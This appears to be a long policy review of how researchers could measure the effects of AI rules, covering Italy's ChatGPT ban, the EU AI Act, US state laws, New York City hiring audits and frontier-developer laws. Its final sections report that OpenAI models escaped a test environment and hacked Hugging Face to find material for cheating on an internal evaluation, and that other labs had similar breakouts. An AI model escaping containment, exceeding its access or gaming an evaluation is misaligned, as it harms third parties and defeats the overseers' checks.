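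Circumvention usually makes the effect of losing a tool look smaller than it is. Suppose 30% of developers use ChatGPT and each would produce 20% less without it. A complete block would cut average output by 6%. If half of those users use a VPN to keep access, the measured fall is 3%.

But setting up a VPN also takes time, which can push the estimate the other way for a day or two. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally attributed the short-lived fall in releases to developers looking for workarounds. If they were right, the fall is weak evidence of how useful ChatGPT was. Whether any of this counts as bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. Evasion and the time spent on workarounds both belong in an estimate of the Italian ban's effect, but they distort an estimate of how useful ChatGPT is to a programmer or of the effect of a ban that nobody could evade.

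Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference because their estimate stays the same when they use only the first week, before many people would have had a VPN. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many people got one that week. Growing VPN use could explain why the loss faded in the second and third weeks, but not why it returned in the fourth.

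Developers could also switch to other AI tools, but the two teams disagree about which ones were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write in 2024 that Italians could still use Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Bonabi and colleagues write that both launched in Europe after the ban, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and the study of share prices gives the same date for Bard. Bonabi and colleagues seem to be right about the launch dates, but they do not consider Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and opened to its first users in February 2023.

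GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code, remained available. To see whether developers had turned to it, Bonabi and colleagues split projects by whether Copilot supported their programming languages. Output fell by 5.2% in projects with supported languages and by 8.5% in the rest. They treat these declines as similar, and the difference is well within the margin of error. But a smaller decline in projects with supported languages is what one would expect if some developers had switched to Copilot, so the test can't rule that out.

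### The 9% fall in share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues classed firms as exposed to AI if they belonged to industries whose tasks ChatGPT could most easily do or speed up, mainly information and professional services. In their main analysis, they compared the performance gap between exposed and other firms in Italy with the same gap among matched firms elsewhere in Europe. By this comparison, exposed Italian firms did 8.7% worse. Two other measures of exposure gave similar figures. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

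More than half of the 8.7% estimate comes from firms outside Italy. Exposed firms in the European comparison group outperformed other firms by 4.7% during the ban, which implies that exposed Italian firms trailed other Italian firms by only about 4%. The 8.7% figure is right if exposed Italian firms would have made the same relative gain without the ban, which may be a strong assumption for a small market. The regression also gives more weight to more valuable companies, so a few large ones could drive the result.

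The timing and size of the fall raise more doubt. A stock event study assumes that prices react quickly to news, but the exposed Italian firms fell only 1.5% behind other Italian firms in the first three days. The gap widened to 5.5% by the end of the ban, even as investors were learning that the ban would be short. By 6 April the press was reporting that OpenAI would offer remedies, and on 12 April the authority announced its conditions for lifting the ban.

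Four weeks of lost work also can't by itself explain a 9% loss in value. For a company worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would lower its value by only about 0.6%. The shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors worry about future Italian regulation. That is possible, but an unrelated setback for a few Italian companies could also explain the loss. They did check that exposed firms had not underperformed when the ratings agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022. Repeating the comparison for many months without a ban would be more informative, because it would show how often a 9% gap appears anyway.

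The same paper has a stronger result about financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' profits. Analysts based in Italy became 10.9 percentage points less likely to issue a forecast in a given month than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company. Comparing analysts of the same company removes the effect of bad news about it. It would not remove any seasonal difference between Italian and foreign analysts, because the comparison months were January to March. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban, as measured by software that detects AI-written text. This is direct evidence that the block changed their behaviour.

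### The privacy harm that nobody measured

None of the four studies measured the harm the Garante was trying to prevent. Gupta (2024, since updated) reports that the March breach affected about 440 Italian users, in a directory entry titled *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. The Garante's wider complaint concerned everyone whose personal data had been used to train ChatGPT, and nobody has a good estimate of how much that harmed them.

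Comparing Italy with its neighbours would not reveal the benefit either, because it spilled over to them. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI gave its new privacy information to users across Europe and, in some cases, to people elsewhere. The privacy changes also outlasted the ban, while most of the disruption to developers ended with it. A study that covers only those four weeks will therefore count nearly all of the disruption and little of the benefit.

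This limits what can be learned from the studies about whether the ban was a mistake. Savat's *A cautionary tale* (2023) quotes Jeremy Bertomeu as saying that the data "demonstrate what can go wrong" when regulators skip cost-benefit analysis and public input. The data do suggest a financial cost, but they can't show how a cost-benefit analysis would have come out, since share prices reflect expected profits and not the value people put on their privacy. Later legal proceedings did not answer that question. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

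The studies also don't measure effects on AI development. The ban took a finished American product away from Italian users, but it did not stop anyone from training a model. The closest evidence is in the 2023 share price paper, which gives the example of Expert.ai, an Italian firm that had announced a product using OpenAI's technology six weeks before the ban. Its shares fell by about 8% on the day of the ban. One firm's share price on one day is weak evidence even about that firm's prospects, and it doesn't show whether the firm developed less AI.

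### Later cut-offs

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models worldwide. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* confirms that Americans also lost access to Fable, although the controls did not apply to them.

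No study of this cut-off seems to have been published, though one may exist, since researchers can work quickly with GitHub data. The cut-off would be harder to study than the Italian ban. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, researchers could have compared American developers with Canadian ones. With everyone cut off, they would have to compare people who had relied on Fable with people who used other companies' models, and the reasons people chose each tool may also affect their output. Fable was new, so few people could have built their work around it, and many of those who had could switch to a rival model. Such a study would therefore estimate Fable's advantage over the next best choice, which could be close to zero even if losing all AI tools would be very harmful.

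## The EU AI Act before and after its first deadlines

The EU's AI Act is taking effect in stages, so it has no single start date. Researchers who studied Italy's ChatGPT ban could agree that it ran from the day Italy blocked the service to the day OpenAI restored it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its first duties applied almost four years later, and its main ones won't apply until December 2027. Within months of the proposal, think tanks were estimating how much it would reduce investment.

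The Act sorts AI by risk. It prohibits a few practices and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, schools and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on.

### Choosing a date

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the schedule as it stands since legislators changed it in July 2026. Each date would give a study a different meaning:

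| Date | What happens | What a change around that date could measure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | What investors and founders expected from a draft |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Certainty about the text, before any duty applies |
| February 2025 | The prohibitions apply | Withdrawal of the banned uses |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | Compliance before anyone could enforce it |
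| August 2026 | Those duties become enforceable | The threat of fines |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | The effect on products in fields such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products apply | The effect on products such as medical devices |

The last two dates used to be August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. Firms that had prepared for August had already spent money on compliance, and a study that measures the Act's effects only from December 2027 would miss that spending.

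The law's content also changed. The 2021 draft regulated particular uses of AI. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) explains that legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after systems like ChatGPT had made the issue unavoidable. We therefore can't learn much about the rules that now bind OpenAI or Google from anyone's reaction to the draft in April 2021.

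One transitional rule might give researchers a comparison group. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for two years the Act applies only to new models, much as American chemical law long treated new chemicals differently from old ones. But a company could hurry a release to qualify for the extra time. Models also go out of date so quickly that few of the exempt ones will have many users by 2027.

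Before a duty applies, a study can measure only the effects of people's expectations. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (July 2021) called the draft the world's most restrictive regulation of AI. Tech Monitor (2021) reported that ITIF's affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, expected the law to cut AI investment by 20%. An investor who believed that forecast might have invested less in Europe even if the forecast was wrong. That would be an effect of proposing the law, but it wouldn't show what the duties cost.

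Firms also disagreed with the Commission about how many of them the law would affect. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms, which suggested that at least 33% of AI systems would count as high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. If the duties cut each affected firm's funding by a fifth, average funding falls by 2% when a tenth of firms are affected and by 6.6% when a third are. The larger drop is much easier to detect, but a researcher can't know in advance which to expect. appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey*, which seems to be the same survey, quotes a manager at the French association Hub France IA as saying that affected firms were considering leaving the EU, but no study seems to have counted how many left.

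### Share prices in April 2021

A stock event study suits a period in which only expectations can change. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), Yi Chen, Zhe Wang and Jing Zhou used one to study the Commission's announcement of the draft Act in April 2021. They found that firms with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns at the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with experience complying with regulation. Firm size, foreign market exposure and lobbying did not explain it.

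Because the window is short, nothing that happened after the spring of 2021 can distort the estimate. Good news about the European economy that week probably does not explain the result, because it would also have raised the share prices of firms with a lot of European business and few AI staff. But the Commission had set out its plan for high-risk AI in a white paper in February 2020, so investors had probably already priced in part of the law.

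The result shows which firms investors expected to cope best with the Act, but not whether the Act made AI firms more or less valuable overall. Suppose that after the announcement, firms hiring many AI staff lose 3% of their value if they do little business in Europe and 1% if they do a lot, while the shares of firms hiring few AI staff don't move. The estimated premium for combining EU presence with AI hiring would then be two percentage points, even though no group of firms had gained value.

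Chen and colleagues call the advantage "jurisdictional capital", meaning that experience with EU regulation helps a firm deal with the next EU law. They also found that firms with a strong EU base and growing AI staff increased the EU share of their revenue when their competitors were less established there. This fits the GDPR studies, in which websites dropped small vendors more often than large ones. This pattern may be bad for innovation, because an established firm's share price can rise when a law keeps new rivals out.

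### A null result for medical devices

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for an effect of the announcement on AI-enabled medical devices. Over a six-year period they tracked approvals, patent filings and venture capital for AI health companies. This kind of comparison is called an interrupted time series, and in its simplest form it fits the equation

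outcome = a + b × time + c × (1 after the announcement, 0 before) + d × (time since the announcement)

Here b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump and d is any change in the slope. The counterfactual is the old trend extended forward.

They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in data from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. That difference isn't evidence of an effect, because the two groups may have differed just as much before the announcement.

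Graham and Nur Akcan conclude that the announcement did not significantly change the number of approved devices, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. But critics mostly worried about the Act's duties, which will now start in August 2028 for AI built into medical devices, more than seven years after the proposal. Companies also began developing many of the devices approved in 2022 or 2023 before the draft was published. At most, a null result at this stage rules out a panic among device makers.

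The test may miss even a large fall in approvals. Suppose a researcher has twelve quarters of data on each side of the announcement, and the count normally varies by 20% around its trend. The standard error of the estimated change at the announcement is then about 16%, so the test would detect a true fall of a third only about half the time.

Another law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, tightened the rules for nearly all devices. It began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. With quarterly data, the effects of the regulation and the proposal are almost impossible to separate. If the device rules had reduced approvals, the drop would have looked like an effect of the AI Act in a before-and-after study. If growing interest in medical AI had raised approvals at the same time, the two effects could have cancelled out and produced the null result.

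### Start-ups, funding and the ChatGPT boom

Researchers can look for a chilling effect by counting new AI start-ups in databases such as Crunchbase. However, a difference-in-differences comparison of the EU and the United States before and after April 2021 would confound any such effect with the boom that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That release came about nineteen months into the "after" period, and the boom was centred on American companies.

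Suppose the Act has no effect. In 2022, founders start 110 AI firms in Europe and 220 in America. In 2023 the American number rises by 50%, because the leading laboratories and their investors are nearby, and the European number rises by 25%. Had Europe kept pace, it would have had 165 new firms instead of about 138, so the method's estimate is that the Act reduced the number of new European AI firms by 17%. Comparing trends in earlier years wouldn't reveal the problem, since the two numbers could have grown in parallel until ChatGPT came out.

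A gap that opened before November 2022 would be more convincing, though it could still be an artefact of the data. Start-ups often enter these databases years after their founding, so if European firms appear later than American ones, the latest years will show a false European decline. Founders may also have relabelled ordinary software firms as AI firms after 2022, perhaps more often in America, where more funding was available.

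American firms are also exposed to the Act, so they are an imperfect comparison group. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, with more of them in the United States than in any other country. Citing the Act doesn't show that a company changed its products because of it, but if some American firms did hold back because of the Act, the comparison would understate its effect on Europe.

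Britain's position in the AI boom is closer to Europe's. Ion's thesis at Central European University compared how businesses in France and Britain adopted AI, but a comparison of only two countries is weak evidence.

A triple difference that compared high-risk fields, such as hiring software, with low-risk fields, such as games, in both Europe and America would probably work better. It would remove the effect of the American boom if ChatGPT helped both kinds of field equally. That is doubtful, because a chatbot is more useful for sorting job applications than for many other things. Another problem is that firms and the Commission disagree about which systems are high-risk.

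The Act's apparent effect on total hiring and funding depends heavily on the date chosen for it. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) gives the median of a published AI hiring index across 27 countries. The median was between 1.5 and 3.4 from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, 6.8 in 2024, and 8.0 in 2025. A researcher who dated the Act to 2021 and stopped in 2023 would find that the average had fallen by 6.3 points, while one who dated it to 2024 would find a rise of 7.8. The slump in technology hiring and the later AI boom are much more likely causes of these changes than the Act.

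The same paper reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so a few funding rounds can decide which region seems to be ahead. It also finds that AI venture capital in the EU's 27 members has not risen back above its 2021 level. That year was exceptional for venture capital nearly everywhere, which weakens the finding as evidence against the Act. Patent comparisons around the Act, such as *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), must account for the same boom.

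### Models that reached Europe late

Product launches have exact dates, and companies often launch the same product in several places. Comparing one company's launches across places removes many differences between firms. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the British research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

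The researchers found 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The total seems to include a release twice if it came late to both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. Most of the delays concerned data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, who also blamed "primarily the GDPR".

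GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The gap between the EU and the UK is 4 percentage points, or about 15 releases in eight years. Those two laws could have caused roughly that gap at most, provided they didn't also delay British launches and nothing peculiar to Britain did. GovAI attributes the gap mainly to European regulators' tougher enforcement of data protection law and their slowness in explaining it, which would make the AI Act's share even smaller.

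Delays also became rarer over time, and the companies withheld no publicly released model from Europe in the first five months of 2026. If the duties that took effect in August 2025 had strongly deterred them from releasing models in Europe, some sign of it should have appeared by then. But the data end before August 2026, when those duties first became enforceable.

The causes of the delays are less certain than their dates. GovAI judged the causes from public sources, which often contain only what a company chose to say. A company that is lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and companies are reluctant to admit that they were short of computing power or that a product wasn't ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed delays that people had linked to the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. Euronews (2026) reported in June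 that Apple was again citing the Digital Markets Act, this time for the delay of its Siri AI. Apple is not among GovAI's four companies, so the 11% doesn't include its delays.

Even when companies are honest, it can be impossible to divide a delay between laws. Suppose a new assistant needs a 60-day privacy review and a 50-day competition review, and the company runs them at the same time. The product arrives 60 days late. Abolishing only the competition law would save no time, abolishing only the privacy law would save 10 days, and abolishing both would save 60. Estimating each law's effect separately would therefore miss most of the delay, but attributing all 60 days to either law would also be wrong.

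Delays look much worse in surveys of users than in the release records. ACT | The App Association, an industry group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms, and about six in ten of those in the EU and UK reported delayed access to the most advanced models. The surveys and the release records could both be right, because a delay to one popular model affects many firms at once. But some firms may have been reporting delays to app features rather than to models. For example, Anthropic brought the Claude 3 Opus web app to the EU 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans.

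### The first months of enforcement

Enforcement since August 2026 is likely to be uneven across countries, which may help researchers. National authorities enforce most of the Act, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority. Around the end of July, the Future of Privacy Forum listed only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact point: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Three more had done so provisionally.

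Countries start enforcing the Act at different dates, a kind of staggered adoption that the GDPR never offered. A researcher could compare firms in countries with a working authority to firms in countries without one. The design would suit local firms, such as a company that sells exam-marking software only to Latvian schools. It would not work for general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises them for the whole EU.

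Compliance has also been incomplete. Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the data they trained on. AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, counted about a third of these summaries as missing in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI, for example, had published one for its GPT 5.6 Luna model but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The group acknowledges that OpenAI might not need to publish a separate summary if Sol is built on Luna. A study of the transparency rules in 2026 would therefore measure their effects under partial compliance.

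No published study seems to measure harm that the Act has prevented. In its first review of the prohibitions, in May 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to assess how they were working. There seems to be no count of how many prohibited systems, such as those that score citizens' behaviour or manipulate people subliminally, Europeans faced before February 2025, so a later count would have no baseline. The Act will also require reports of serious AI incidents, but counts of those reports will have the same defect as counts of data breaches.

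The newest prohibition may be easier to study. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Police forces and charities already collect reports of such images, which provide a baseline. But the images cross borders easily, and the EU's Digital Services Act also applies to some of them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under that law, over risks that included sexually explicit images manipulated with X's Grok chatbot. If reports fall in 2027, the cause could be either law or a change that X made to Grok for its own reasons.

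## AI laws in the US states

The effects of the EU's AI Act are hard to measure because it covers 27 countries at once and the ChatGPT boom in the United States makes that country a poor comparison group. The American states look much more promising because they share a currency and a federal government, got ChatGPT on the same day, and pass different laws at different dates. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws passed by 29 states in 2026 by 1 July, after 46 states passed at least one in 2025. A researcher could compare the states that have a given law with those that don't, but this is complicated because states copy one another, companies treat many of them as a single market, and the federal government has threatened to override their laws.

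### Copying, national products and federal threats

In 2025 California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as if to a friend. The laws require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and steps to deal with risks such as self-harm. Another 14 states passed similar laws in the first half of 2026, most of them based on the first two. Having 16 states with nearly the same law gives researchers more statistical power than having one, but it also leaves fewer states without a law to compare them with, before anyone has had time to see an effect. States also tend to copy a law when their own voters become worried. If a local teenager's suicide prompts a chatbot law, parents and schools in that state will probably become more watchful too, and a study would mistake the effects of their vigilance for effects of the law.

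If a chatbot company shows the warning to all its American users because running two versions costs more than running one, any reduction in harm will be the same in every state, and difference-in-differences will estimate an effect of zero. Laws on businesses that already run separately in each state should be easier to study. Brennen counts at least six new laws that restrict how health insurers use AI, and insurers already sell different plans in different states.

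Federal threats affect both which state AI laws exist and how seriously companies take them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws by July, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks the threats may have contributed. Part of the fall is because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd years. The order also named child safety and data centres as areas to be left to the states, and states passed many laws on both. The state AI laws that exist in 2026 are therefore partly the ones legislators expected to survive federal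 challenges.

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a much narrower law, weeks before the main duties were due to apply and before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. A study that counts Colorado as a regulated state from 2024 can therefore measure only how companies acted in anticipation of a law that never applied in its original form.

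Expectations about whether state AI laws would survive also changed quickly, and such changes can alter a law's effect even when its text stays the same. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal in the House to override state AI laws for three years. By November, one of the proposal's two sponsors instead wanted a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place. A company might have to choose between spending $1 million to comply with a state law and ignoring it, which would lead to a $3 million fine if the law survived. If the company gave the law a 25% chance of surviving in June, it would expect to lose $0.75 million by ignoring it, so it would wait. If it put the chance at 50% in November, the expected loss would be $1.5 million, so it would comply.

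Full federal pre-emption and a federal floor would both end the current natural experiment between states. Pre-emption would create a new one, because the strict states' laws would stop applying on a single date while nothing changed in the other states. A floor would bring the unregulated states under a similar rule and leave no comparison group.

### AI content in election campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws on AI-generated election content. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, and the other 24 require a label. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined whether candidates in these states used less AI. They listed 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025, for offices from mayor to US senator, and collected text and images from their websites, emails and posts on X. A commercial detector scored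 the text, an OpenAI model labelled the images, and the researchers combined the results into a score for each candidate from 0 (no AI) to 1 (all AI). The average was about 0.06.

The researchers found nothing to score for almost 5,800 candidates, which left 7,175 for the main regression. That regression uses two-way fixed effects, which can give misleading estimates when states adopt laws at different dates.

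| Candidates | Number | Estimated effect of a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The overall estimate is imprecise, though Gueorguieva and colleagues describe it as "essentially zero". They mistakenly write that the coefficients approximate proportional differences, which would make −0.018 a fall of about 2%. They rescaled the scores with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which barely changes small numbers, so −0.018 is a fall of 0.018 in a score that averages about 0.06. The interval includes effects ranging from the removal of nearly all AI content to an increase of almost 40%.

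The statistically significant fall among federal candidates is fragile too. The regression can estimate a law's effect only from states where federal candidates ran both before and after it took effect. But 938 of the 956 federal candidates on the researchers' list ran in 2024, and the other 18 ran in nine special elections in 2023 and 2025. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of people, and the usual margin of error is far too narrow when the law changes in so few places. One check on this result, which codes the laws differently, gives an estimate of −0.063. That fall is as large as the average score of a House candidate in 2024, and it is hard to believe that laws about deceptive content removed that much AI from campaigns.

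Another model in the same paper relies more on differences between states, and its estimates have the opposite sign. Candidates under a disclosure law had scores about 6% higher than candidates in states without a law, and candidates under a prohibition about 15% higher. This is probably reverse causation, with legislators reacting in states where campaigns took up AI early, rather than the laws encouraging campaigns to use AI. The 15% figure also comes from only two states, Texas and Minnesota, so it includes anything else unusual about campaigns there. Two-way fixed effects removes lasting differences of this kind by comparing each state with itself over time, but then it can use only the 14 states whose status changed.

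Even a much larger study of this kind would reveal little about whether the laws work, because it counts all AI content, including a candidate's biography that a volunteer polished with a chatbot. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, and many apply only in the last one to four months before an election. If 2% of campaigns' AI content were deceptive and the laws eliminated all of it, the average score would fall from 0.060 to 0.0588. The margin of error is 0.041, more than thirty times as large as that change, so the study could not detect the effect. The study also leaves out video, where a convincing fake of a candidate is most likely to appear.

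The detectors add more error. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated according to an earlier study, the image detector's results differed from the earlier labels 22% of the time. It missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. It flagged only 6.1% of images in campaign posts, so its false alarm rate there must have been lower, but even a 5% false alarm rate would mean that most of the flagged images were not AI-generated. These errors make the measured effect smaller than the true one, even when they are equally common in every state. At the error rates in the test, a true fall of 10 percentage points in the share of AI images would be measured as a fall of less than 6.

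Gueorguieva and colleagues reject a causal reading and offer the figures as a baseline for later elections. They found one campaign website that disclosed its use of AI, and no disclosure on any of 505 posts with a flagged image. The missing labels aren't evidence that candidates broke the law, because most of the laws require a label only if the content is deceptive. A better study would collect images and videos that fact-checkers had judged deceptive and compare how many carried labels in states with and without a law. The sample would be small, but it would cover the kind of content the laws regulate.

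### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain software in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection started enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and race. This is the rate at which the software selects that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers must publish the results.

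Very few employers published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen published audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. By November 2024, researchers who searched for every public audit had found 116, in a city with many thousands of employers.

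The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer that publishes no audit may use no such software, may think its use falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so nobody knows the true rate of compliance.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the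 city handled complaints. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

With compliance this low, even a large benefit from auditing would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose that 5% of employers carry out an audit, roughly the share in the *Null Compliance* sample, and that auditing leads them to hire 10% more people from the groups their software had disadvantaged. The increase across all employers is then only 0.5%. Because this effect is a twentieth as large as it would be if every employer carried out an audit, a study would need about 400 times as many employers to detect it. A finding of no effect on hiring in New York would therefore be a fair assessment of the law as employers obeyed it, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether bias audits work.

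The published ratios aren't a reliable guide either, because employers can see their results before publishing them. Suppose that five employers have ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.76. If the two with the lowest ratios stop using the software, or decide that the law doesn't apply to them, the published average is 0.9, and New York's hiring software would look nearly fair. There is also no earlier average to compare it with, since hardly any employers published these ratios before the law.

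Stricter enforcement would give researchers a second date to study, probably a better one than July 2023 because more employers would change what they do. Researchers could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, in New York and in cities without the law, before and after the city begins fining violators. They would have to leave out large employers that use the same software nationwide or study them separately. Chance variation would still be hard to estimate with only one regulated city.

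### The frontier developer laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

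*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. SB 53 could do that well and still produce no good evidence about its own effect. The state laws cover perhaps ten companies, and each offers much the same models in every state. If SB 53 makes a model safer, people in Texas benefit as much as people in California, so Texas can't serve as a comparison group. The later start in New York and Illinois doesn't help, because the laws there cover the same companies.

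The remaining option is to compare the years before and after the law, but the events are rare. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A study can't measure a fall in events that happen less than once a decade, so it would have to count less serious incidents.

Suppose that frontier developers have four serious incidents a year and that a law cuts this to two. A researcher compares equal periods before and after the law. If the law had no effect, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either period. If it halves the rate, the chance that a given incident falls in the earlier period is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or two thirds. The researcher needs enough incidents to tell two thirds from a half. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number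 is

N = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68

One year on each side of SB 53 yields six incidents on average, so collecting 68 takes more than eleven years on each side, or about 23 years in all. Frontier models in today's sense didn't exist eleven years before the law.

A shorter study would very likely miss the effect. With one year on each side and six incidents, the result is statistically significant only if all six came before the law. If the law halves incidents, that happens only about 9% of the time (⅔ to the sixth power). Smaller effects take far more data to detect. If the law cuts incidents by a quarter, from four a year to three, the same formula gives a required total of about 382 incidents, or 55 years on each side.

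These figures are optimistic because they assume that nothing else changes. If the spread of AI agents would double the number of incidents every year, a law that halves them would leave the count in its first year the same as the year before. Incidents also come in clusters. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in late July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. If one company's disclosure prompted the others to check their own records, the events were not independent, and detecting a law's effect would require more of them.

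### What counts as an incident

California's official count of critical AI safety incidents will start late and will probably miss important cases. SB 53 requires developers to report these incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Cal OES must give the legislature its first annual report on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and no equivalent figure exists for the years before the law. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's text, so outside researchers may not be able to check how officials counted the incidents.

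The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 AI agents, was probably the best-known AI incident of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a Cal OES official told state legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is far from clear whether the three state laws required a report, since each words its definition of a critical safety incident differently. The official count for July 2026 could therefore be zero even though a serious incident occurred.

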